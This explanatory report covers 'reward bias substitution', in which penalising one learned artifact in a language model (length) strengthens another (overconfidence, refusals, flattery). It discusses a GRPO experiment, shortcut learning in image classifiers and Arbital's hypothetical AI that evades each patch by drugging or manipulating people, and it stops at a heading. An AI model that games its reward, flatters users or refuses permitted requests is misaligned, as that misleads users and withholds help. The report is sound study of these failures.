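# When suppressing one training artifact in a language model strengthens another

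## How penalising one habit can strengthen another

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of post-training relies on judgements about which of two answers is better, and these judgements also teach the model habits its developers did not want, such as padding answers, flattering the user or refusing harmless questions. In this report, an artifact is an unwanted habit that a model learns in post-training.

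A developer who notices an artifact will usually penalise it, for instance by subtracting points for every extra word, and then retrain the model. This can make the answers shorter and better, but sometimes they become shorter and worse in a new way, because the training signal still rewards some other bad habit and the model now shows more of it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this second result "reward bias substitution" in *Reward Bias Substitution*; a plainer word is relocation.

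### From preferences to a trained model

Reward training begins with comparisons. A person, or another language model, reads a prompt with two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They adjust its weights until the preferred answers tend to receive the higher numbers. The usual statistical recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

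$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A one-point lead means that A should win about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%.

The choices record what people preferred but not why. If judges like careful answers, and careful answers are usually long, then length predicts the judges' choices, and a reward model that adds points for length can fit the data about as well as one that measures care. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not solve this problem because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, many different reward functions explain the same preferences, whatever the size of the sample. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, a score that only stands in for the quality the developers want.

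The language model in training goes by the name of policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A policy that chased the score without limit could end up writing strange text that happens to score well, so developers also charge it for moving away from the starting model, the model from which reward training begins. For a prompt x and answers y, the policy π should make this quantity as large as possible:

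$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The left-hand term is the average proxy reward of the policy's answers. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the starting model give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. The number β (beta) sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

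This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy π\* gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability of that answer times exp(reward / β). If Z is the sum we divide by to make the new probabilities add up to one, the objective rearranges into β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best available policy is π\* itself. A real training run stops after a limited number of steps, before it reaches π\*, but the formula shows which way training pushes the policy.

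Three procedures will come up repeatedly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the policy write a batch of answers to each prompt and makes the answers that score above the batch average more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the starting model as the score. Best-of-N draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. It changes no weights, so it takes little compute to show what a reward model would favour under optimisation pressure.

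### Four answers and one fix

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A starting model gives each of four possible answers to a factual question a probability of 25%. β is 1. A right answer has a real quality of 2, and a wrong one has 1. The reward model measures quality correctly but adds a bonus of 1.5 for length and another of 1.5 for a confident tone. An answer is called hedged if it expresses uncertainty and blunt if it doesn't.

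| Answer | Proxy reward | Share after training | Reward without the length bonus | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged, right | 3.5 (2 + 1.5 for length) | 51% | 2.0 | 25% |
| Long, padded, wrong | 2.5 (1 + 1.5 for length) | 19% | 1.0 | 9% |
| Short, blunt, wrong | 2.5 (1 + 1.5 for confidence) | 19% | 2.5 | 41% |
| Short, hedged, right | 2.0 (no bonus) | 11% | 2.0 | 25% |

When training uses both bonuses, the model gives long answers about 70% of the time. To reduce this, the developers remove the length bonus and train again from the same starting model. Long answers drop to 34%, but blunt wrong answers rise from 19% to 41% and right answers fall from 62% to 50%, which developers would miss if they checked only length. The starting model was also right 50% of the time, so removing the length bonus eliminates the entire gain in correctness from reward training.

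The blunt answer scores 2.5 in both runs. Its probability rose because its strongest rival, the long right answer, lost the 1.5-point length bonus that had kept it on top, and probabilities have to add up to one. The bonus was a flaw, but it had favoured a good answer. The short right answer's probability rose by the same factor of about 2.2, but its score is still half a point below the blunt answer's.

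If the developers had used the same starting model and reward model but removed the confidence bonus first, leaving the length bonus in place, the share of right answers would have risen from 62% to 73%. The share of long answers would also have risen, from 70% to 82%, but this time most developers would accept the side effect.

### The conditions for relocation

Relocation can happen only when the proxy reward favours more than one imperfect sign of quality. If the length bonus had been the only flaw in the example, removing it would have left a score that tracked quality alone, with no second flaw for the model to exploit. When both bonuses are removed, the share of right answers settles at 73% and the share of long answers at 50%.

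The signs must also go together, or exclude one another, in the answers that the model writes. In the four-answer example, no answer is both long and blunt, so making long answers less likely makes the blunt one more likely. If the starting model instead wrote all eight combinations of long or short, blunt or hedged, and right or wrong equally often, and the bonuses still added up, blunt answers would make up 82% of the output with or without the length bonus, and the fix would change only length. Lamparth and colleagues therefore require the features to be correlated and each to be partly informative about quality.

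Ties of this kind exist in real models. The same researchers collected 14,375 open-ended replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controls for model and prompt. The researchers found no reliable link between siding with the poster and length when they asked the models for only a verdict. A developer who penalises length has reason to check for flattery afterwards, though the link between brevity and flattery does not prove that a length penalty will increase flattery.

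Relocation also requires optimisation to continue after the fix, because correcting a reward model changes no answers until someone uses it to train a model or select answers. The size of the effect depends on how strongly training optimises the reward. At β = 5, where drift is penalised heavily, removing the length bonus raises the blunt wrong answer only from 24% to 28%, and right answers fall by half a percentage point. At β = 0.5, the blunt wrong answer rises from 10% to 56%, and right answers fall from 80% to 41%. Doubling every score at β = 1 has exactly the same effect as halving β. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore train quite different policies, and a fix that rescales the reward changes how strongly training optimises it as well as which answers it favours.

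### What a fix can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing two finished policies, one trained on the original proxy reward and the other on the edited one, with the same β and starting model. They check whether real quality rose or fell, and whether any off-target feature changed. An off-target feature is one that the fix was not aimed at and that does not itself make answers better.

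| Real quality | Off-target features stay put | Some off-target feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with some relocation |
| Unchanged | No effect | Relocation, at no net cost |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful relocation |

In the invented example, removing the length bonus is harmful relocation. Removing the confidence bonus is success with some relocation, since length rose slightly while correctness improved. This second outcome is the easiest to mistake for plain success, because every measure of overall quality improves.

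Overcorrection lowers quality without strengthening another artifact, and it has two different causes. The penalty may be too strong, in which case a weaker one fixes the problem. Or the penalised feature may carry real information. Some questions need long answers, for example, and penalising all length as padding removes explanation that readers wanted. Weakening the penalty does not generally fix this second problem.

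The label "no effect" is slightly misleading. It covers fixes that change the reward model's scores but not the policy's behaviour, which tends to happen when the policy had hardly been exploiting the feature. Taken literally, it also covers a length penalty that shortens answers and does no other good or harm. The right-hand column counts changes in either direction, so it would include a length penalty that made answers less flattering as well as one that made them more flattering. Whether a case in that column should be called relocation depends on the direction of the change.

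The same procedure can also produce different outcomes depending on which answers a developer uses to estimate the correction. A developer may measure how much a reward model favours length on one audit set, a fixed collection of answers used for checking, and get a success, then repeat the procedure on another set and get relocation. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot use scores on an audit set to distinguish success from harmful relocation or overcorrection.

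### Nearest unblocked strategies

The worry that a patch may only move a problem is older than the reward training of chatbots. An early statement of it is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. The article describes an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As its abilities grow, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty of 100 points for administering heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it starts inventing an unlisted one. In later rounds it pays humans to administer the heroin, then plans an advertising campaign so that people will take the drug voluntarily. Each time the programmers block the best remaining option, the next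 best is a similar one that the wording of the ban doesn't quite cover.

Arbital limits the prediction to cases that meet three conditions. First, the system must be searching through options, so that when one is blocked it finds a similar one that serves the same end. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the similar options. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can ban the centre square and verify that no other square is nearly equivalent, but nobody can do the same for all possible chemicals. Third, the programmers must lack an exact specification of what they value, since with one they would not need patches.

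Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* takes up the idea and asks whether an AI could learn the rule behind the patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. It is then told not to break white vases, but it breaks a blue one, and the list of forbidden colours grows. Armstrong suggested treating each patch as an example from which the robot could infer that it should break no vases at all. He then asked whether an AI could learn from patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it should not imprison small children. He left that harder question open, and he worried that the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead. One commenter objected that nobody who understands a system would write a patch as narrow as "no white vases". A later comment, apparently by Armstrong, says that he no longer really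 agrees with the post.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. It used warships as fuel tenders so that fresh ships in the rear could swap places with damaged ones at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow the swap down. By Lenat's account, the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed, including one that let damaged ships sink themselves to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet.

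This story carries over only partly to reward training. The imagined happiness machine is an agent that plans toward a goal, and each new round begins when it becomes more capable and gains more options. The formula for the trained policy assumes none of this. It shifts probability among a fixed set of answers, so penalising one habit can strengthen another without any planning or gain in ability. Arbital's description also covers "some other search" besides a goal-directed agent's. Reward training fits that description, but the training algorithm does the searching and the policy is the result.

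The substitute habit differs as well, because overconfidence does not resemble padding the way cocaine resembles heroin or a blue vase resembles a white one. Under the formula, the habit that takes over is whichever one combines a high remaining reward with a fair probability in the starting model, however little it resembles the penalised habit. Nor is the patch too narrow, as Armstrong's were, since a penalty per word applies to every long answer. Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes two reasons why difficulties come back after each patch. One is that an agent has a standing reason to get round it. The other, which is closer to reward training, is that what people want is complicated and the stated target is simple, so the behaviour that scores highest keeps turning out to be something people don't want. This second problem can arise without an agent that schemes.

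In their 2026 experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise a reward model's score minus a length penalty, and the penalty left the model more confident and less accurate. A commenter on the article about unblocked strategies, addressed by others as Paul, doubted that anyone would ever build a system to maximise some quantity and rule out bad solutions with an ad hoc penalty, because the approach looked doomed to him. He was thinking of advanced agents with explicitly written goals, but the objective in the experiment has the same form.

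### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers make a useful test because they only label pictures and have no goals to pursue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. The object, such as a fire hydrant for an urban car or a cow for a country car, also matched 95% of the time, independently of the background. Background and object are shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in training but are not what the classifier is meant to identify.

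After ordinary training, the network was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the usual mix of cues. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were, so the network was plainly using both shortcuts. Li and colleagues then applied four known correction methods, all of which require a label for the shortcut cue in each picture. When they supplied labels for the background alone, all four methods reduced the accuracy drop from misleading backgrounds but increased the drop from misleading objects by factors of 1.2 to 3.2. The pattern reversed when they supplied labels for the object alone. The most extreme result came from discarding training pictures until the groups were equal in size, which eliminated the drop from misleading objects but raised the drop from misleading backgrounds from about 15 points to 60.

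With labels for both shortcuts, no method increased reliance on either one compared with ordinary training, but accuracy on the usual mix of pictures fell to about 90% for three of the methods and to 71% for the one that discards pictures. The paper's own method, which trains a separate final layer on pictures altered to disrupt each shortcut, kept accuracy at 96.7% and reduced the losses to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. It doesn't need shortcut labels on individual pictures, but someone has to know which shortcuts exist.

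UrbanCars is artificial, and its two shortcuts are very strong. The same side effects appeared on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but were weaker. The researchers found that classifiers treat a watermark as a sign of a cardboard carton. Adding a watermark to test images raised accuracy on the carton class by 30 points under ordinary training, and by 36 points after training meant to reduce reliance on texture. Many of the other increases were only a few per cent, too small to be strong evidence individually. A survey of the field, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), lists the risk among its open problems and notes that the usual tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not whether it now uses anything better.

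Li and colleagues describe the effect as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a mechanism in which that reliance need not increase. In a simplified linear classifier, each cue adds a fixed amount to a label's score, and the classifier picks the label with the highest total. If a picture has a misleading watermark and a helpful background, the background helps to outweigh the watermark. Training the classifier to ignore backgrounds leaves the watermark's weight unchanged, but the watermark may now determine the label. Alavi calls this the loss of accidental support. The long right answer in the invented example lost its support in the same way when its length bonus disappeared.

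In simulations, the direction of each change in accuracy matched Alavi's theory 99.4% of the time. The effect also appeared in composite photographs of birds, where the shortcuts were a background and a watermark. Training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. But it raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of pictures from 66.5% to 93.4%, and training that covered both shortcuts raised it to 98.2%. The theory also predicts these gains, because the worst group in the linear model is the one in which every remaining shortcut misleads, so making the classifier ignore one of them can only help that group.

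Reward training has no such floor. A classifier labels the pictures it is given, and a fix doesn't change the mix of pictures, but a policy writes its own answers. When a fix removes what made a good kind of answer score best, the policy produces fewer answers of that kind and more of whichever kind now scores best. Average quality can then fall, as it did in the invented example.

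## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tried a fix like the invented one on a real model. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with about three billion weights, and trained it with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored each answer, and the researchers subtracted a charge for length:

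$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

A token is a word or a piece of one. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty, so a 200-token answer loses 8 points when λ is 4 and 16 points when λ is 8. The researchers trained four models with λ at 4, four at 8 and four at 0, changing only the random seed within each group. All twelve runs lasted 600 steps with β at 0.02, and for each prompt the policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens. The four runs without a penalty are the control, since they had the same starting model, reward model and amount of training as the others.

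### Measures and results

After training, the researchers measured average length on 50 new prompts and tested knowledge with 1,000 questions each from MMLU and TriviaQA. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and the model had to answer with only a letter. TriviaQA has trivia questions without options, so the model had to produce the answer itself, along with a probability that it was right. A different language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each TriviaQA answer matched the reference answer.

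The researchers calculated three measures from the stated probabilities. Mean stated confidence is the average of those probabilities. For expected calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, took the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The error is zero if the share of right answers matches the stated confidence at every level, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 if it separates them perfectly.

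To measure sycophancy, the researchers let the model answer a question and then had the user push back. They counted how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it changed its answer at all.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
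| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Right answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |
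| All answers changed after pushback | 0.72 | 0.67 (0.63–0.71) | 0.71 (0.67–0.75) | 0.70 (0.66–0.75) |

Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. At λ = 8, answers were 17% shorter than in the control and MMLU accuracy was intact, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the fix. But on TriviaQA the same models were wrong more often and slightly more confident. All four changes on TriviaQA (accuracy, confidence, calibration error and AUROC) were statistically significant at λ = 8. At λ = 4 they were at or near the edge of significance, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with a mild penalty doing little harm.

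Sycophancy showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the starting model already gave way so often that the rate had little room to rise. This explanation is not very convincing, because training without the penalty had lowered the rate at which the model abandoned right answers to 0.58, and at λ = 4 it was back at 0.65. The test also covered only giving way under pressure, whereas the earlier link between short replies and flattery concerned siding with the user in a personal conflict.

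The control runs, which used reward training without the length penalty, left accuracy, confidence and calibration about where they had been before training, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from reward training itself. Reward training had been a possible cause because Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found preliminary signs in 2024 that it makes answers more assertive. The runs were short, though, and longer training might have raised confidence even without the penalty.

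In the control, training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the 256-token cap left little room, so there was little padding to remove. Answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's at λ = 4 and 22 tokens shorter at λ = 8. The stronger penalty therefore did more than undo the lengthening from this round of training.

### Why a shorter answer might sound surer

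Lamparth and colleagues explain the result through hedging. "I'm not certain, but it may have been 1912" takes more words than "1912". If a reward model also scores the hedged version lower, the policy loses reward twice, once for sounding unsure and once for length. Without the length penalty, a reward model that scores long answers higher might have offset part of the loss for sounding unsure.

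Evidence supports several parts of this account. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that models can write longer answers when they are uncertain. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) appended different confidence ratings to otherwise identical answers, and reward models gave higher scores to the versions with higher ratings. This preference probably starts with people, since Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced it to human raters, who marked down expressions of uncertainty in the comparisons that reward models learn from.

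In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested hedging directly on five reward models, including the one from the GRPO runs. They took questions from four benchmarks and wrote two versions of each right and wrong answer, a plain one and one that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model should rank the plain right answer first, then the hedged right one, the hedged wrong one and the plain wrong one, because a wrong answer does less harm when it comes with a warning. All five models instead scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer also reduced how often they ranked it above a wrong one, by an average of 22.6%.

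In a second test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. They then checked whether each model chose higher labels on the questions where it could also pick out the right answer. The Skywork model from the GRPO runs had the highest correlation of the five, at 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the next best and almost zero for the worst. When the researchers removed the directions in its activations that corresponded to the confidence labels, the correlation fell to 0.13. Its preference for confidence therefore partly reflected which questions it could answer, although Lamparth and colleagues treat confidence as irrelevant to quality when they classify their result.

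Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the same reward model in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, 10 of the 17 candidate features raised the reward model's score but made responses worse in the judgement of a stronger language model. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover confidence, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy need not learn every flaw in its reward model.

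All of this evidence concerns reward models scoring fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether confidence earned the policy more reward after the penalty. They describe how to check this by taking several of the trained policy's answers to each prompt and testing whether the more confident ones score higher when length is held constant. They also did not count hedges in the policy's answers, so it is an inference that the penalty removed any. Nor did they measure other possible substitutes, such as politeness and formatting.

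The mechanism is also hard to connect to the result. The penalty applied to open-ended answers of up to 256 tokens, where a hedge adds a dozen or so. In the TriviaQA test, the model had to give a brief answer and a number for its confidence, and "0.6" is no longer than "0.9". The mechanism can explain the higher stated confidence only if a habit of dropping hedges in prose carried over to a setting where expressing doubt takes no extra tokens. Training often spreads habits in this way, but the experiment did not test whether it happened here.

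### Whether lost accuracy explains the result

Suppose the penalty made the model wrong more often but had no effect on its confidence. In the control, 56 of every 100 TriviaQA answers were right, compared with 41 at λ = 8. Suppose, then, that 15 of the right answers became wrong, regardless of how confident the model was in them, and that each kept the probability the model had stated for it.

Mean confidence would then stay at 0.80 while accuracy fell to 0.41, and the gap between them would grow from 0.24 to 0.39. The observed gap was 0.43, so lost accuracy accounts for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase, about four fifths, and the rise in confidence accounts for the rest.

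The same assumption predicts the fall in AUROC. There would now be 59 wrong answers, of which 44 were wrong before and 15 are new. A right answer still beats one of the old wrong answers 72% of the time. Against a new one it wins only half the time, because both come from the same pool of formerly right answers:

$$\frac{44}{59} \times 0.72 + \frac{15}{59} \times 0.50 \approx 0.66$$

The experiment found 0.65, so the weaker link between confidence and correctness is about what would result if the model had lost right answers at random. It doesn't necessarily mean that the penalty changed how the model expresses confidence.

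That leaves the rise in mean stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, with intervals that meet at 0.82. The rise is still a bad sign, since a model that has become less reliable should become less confident, and "overconfident" fairly describes the trained policy whatever the cause. But the case is harmful relocation, as Lamparth and colleagues classify it, only if confidence rose because the penalty redirected training towards it. If this small rise is incidental, the case looks more like overcorrection.

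They argue that overcorrection isn't the explanation, because MMLU accuracy held and so the model had not lost ability in general. That does suggest the model still had the knowledge. But an MMLU answer is a single letter chosen from a list, so a change in answering style has little chance to lower the score. A penalty that harmed the way the model composes answers could lower TriviaQA accuracy without lowering MMLU accuracy, whether or not relocation occurred.

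The strength of the penalty also makes overcorrection plausible. At λ = 8, saving 50 tokens is worth 4 points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, a 4-point lead means a judge should prefer the higher-scoring answer 98% of the time. So when two answers to a prompt differed by 50 tokens, the shorter one could win even if the reward model's scores implied it was almost certainly worse. The researchers chose λ by hand and did not fit it to the reward model's actual length bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend that when a fix lowers quality, developers test weaker versions to see whether any helps. Neither penalty in this experiment significantly improved accuracy on either test, but a λ of 1 or 2 might have.

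Accuracy also varied a great deal between runs. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would be only about 3 points on either side of one run's accuracy. The interval at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, so most of its width must come from differences between the four seeds. At least one run probably ended near 0.3 or lower and at least one near 0.5 or higher. A penalty that damages some runs badly and others hardly at all is a hazard for developers, who usually train once. The average of 0.41 may not describe any of the four models well, and it would help to know how the worst one behaved.

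The model may have been declining to answer. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals in the TriviaQA test. They argue that more refusals are unlikely because rescaling the confidence scores would not remove the falls in accuracy and AUROC, but that argument addresses a different concern, that only the confidence scores had shifted. A reply of "I don't know" doesn't match the reference answer, so it would lower accuracy just as a wrong guess does. The grader could also have rejected correct answers that were too short to match. Reading the transcripts of the worst run would show whether either happened.

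The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a length penalty can damage factual accuracy and calibration while length and exam scores look fine, but weaker evidence that confidence replaced length as the training artifact. It used only one small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one grader. However, it did measure confidence in the trained policy, which none of the 30 published works on reward bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had done.

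### Refusals after a length penalty

Refusals do appear in another experiment with a similar penalty. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Their method, EPPO, penalises a change in the size of the signals passing through the network's last layer. For comparison, they also trained models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm that does the same job as GRPO, with and without a length penalty.

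As in the GRPO runs, the length penalty was a fixed amount per token. Lamparth and colleagues report that answers from the penalised models still got worse late in training, as judged by GPT-4, and that Miao and colleagues identified the remaining exploit as over-cautious refusal. A refusal is short, so a length penalty would favour it over a full answer. The penalty therefore plausibly shifted the models from long answers to refusals, a different habit from the one in the GRPO runs.

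But the length penalty may not have caused the refusals. Miao and colleagues name both excessive redundancy and excessive caution as patterns that reward models favour in ordinary training. If a policy has learned to pad and to refuse, a length penalty can remove the padding and leave refusals as the most visible fault without making them more common. Miao and colleagues gave examples of refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised models refused, which would help show whether the penalty increased refusals or only made them more noticeable.

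The paper's results also suggest that the penalty helped overall. With Llama-3-8B on prompts about harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's answers to those of unpenalised PPO in 78% of comparisons and the reverse in 10%. Against PPO with a length penalty, the figures were 52% and 18%. On summaries of Reddit posts, they were 66% and 13% without the penalty, and 46% and 22% with it. The length-penalised model lost by less on all four sets of test prompts, and the same was true with Llama 2. Because each PPO model was compared with EPPO and not with the other, these results do not prove that the penalised model would win a direct comparison, but they make it unlikely that the penalty did more harm than good in these runs. If refusals did increase, the penalty probably still helped overall but shifted part of the problem to refusals.

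### Length penalties in reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out its working, often at great length, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models on problems with known solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming, so a program can check the answer and no reward model is needed. Long working is expensive, and developers often charge for it. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

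$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma \cdot \text{length} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here γ (gamma) is a small number that keeps the length penalty from outweighing correctness. According to the same paper, simply adding such a penalty to the correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty's size does not match the problem's difficulty. With GRPO, this could happen when a problem is so easy that all the answers in the batch are right. Length is then the only thing that separates their scores, so training only pushes the model towards shorter answers. The habits it learns there can hurt it on problems that need more steps.

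The danger is greater when the length penalty also applies to wrong answers. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, the shortest one scores best, which rewards the model for giving up early. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure consistent with this. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty applied throughout training led the model to exploit the reward by drastically shortening its reasoning, and its performance suffered.

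These failures are relevant to the GRPO result because the reward depends only on correctness and length, so a preference for confidence in the reward cannot be what lowers accuracy. The model overcorrects by making its answers too short. A length penalty can therefore lower accuracy without a second bias for the model to exploit, which makes the simpler explanation of the TriviaQA result more credible.

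Most of the remedies that researchers have tried tie the length penalty to accuracy. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method called Short-RL that penalizes length only in correct answers, or turns the penalty off when accuracy in the batch drops. Another method, ASRR, applies the penalty only after the model has reached a target accuracy. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) introduced a penalty that grows or shrinks as accuracy changes during training. The adaptive penalty shortened answers to math problems by more than half with comparable accuracy, and it avoided the training collapse that occurred with a fixed penalty.

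Models can therefore write much shorter answers without losing accuracy, although mathematical working may contain more that a model can safely drop than a 200-token chat answer does. These methods also depend on a check that the GRPO runs lacked. In those runs, no part of the reward measured whether an answer was true, and the penalty per token stayed the same however many correct answers the policy lost.

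## Length control, formatting and the preference for short wrong answers

Chat models have a recognisable layout of headings, bold phrases, bullet points and the occasional emoji. There is strong evidence that judges and reward models favour formatting. There is very little evidence that length control made them favour it more, although a common explanation for the layout is that models turned to formatting when developers and leaderboards stopped rewarding length. A better-measured side effect of length control is that some reward models now give long answers lower scores even when they are correct.

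### How leaderboards adjust for length and style

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The raw score is the share of comparisons that the model wins. GPT-4 tends to pick the longer answer, so a model can raise its score just by writing more. In 2024 Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices. In simplified form:

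$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta L$$

Here p is the chance that the model wins, ΔL is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and b is how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The adjusted win rate is the value of p when ΔL is zero. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and length adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Then a, the log-odds without length's contribution, is −0.09, and the adjusted win rate is 48%. The adjustment turns a win over the baseline into a narrow loss, although the model's answers are the same.

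The regression cannot distinguish padding from explanation. If longer answers won because they contained more of what the user wanted, the adjustment removes that advantage too. The regression also has no term for formatting, so a model that wins because of its bold text keeps that advantage, except to the extent that heavily formatted answers are also longer.

Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people, who see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and pick one. In August 2024 its operators, a research group called LMSYS, asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their solution, which adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking:

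$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B)]}}$$

θ is a model's strength, and s is a list of numbers for the length of an answer and its use of markdown, the plain-text codes that produce headings, lists and bold type. The weights γ are the same for every model. The regression estimates strengths and weights together, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

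This changed the order of the models, but it could not correct for every difference between these two. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading individual contests, notes that GPT-4o-mini has a distinctive style of lists and line breaks and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. The style terms can account for the length of a refusal but not for how annoying it is.

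The operators later noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and suspected that this also won votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds controls for the number of emojis and for sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Arena cautions that the analysis is observational and that cheerful answers might also be better ones. Arena announced in 2025 that sentiment control would soon extend to every leaderboard category, but that plan does not show which controls the ranking uses in 2026. Other leaderboards have also adopted style control, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

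The operators controlled for length and markdown and then saw models become more effusive, which is consistent with relocation but is only anecdotal evidence for it. Adjusting a leaderboard does not change any reward model, and it can affect training only if developers choose or tune their models to do well on the adjusted ranking. Nobody compared models whose developers did this with models whose developers did not. People may also have liked cheerful answers all along, in which case reward models trained on their votes would have favoured those answers with or without style control.

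### How strongly judges favour formatting

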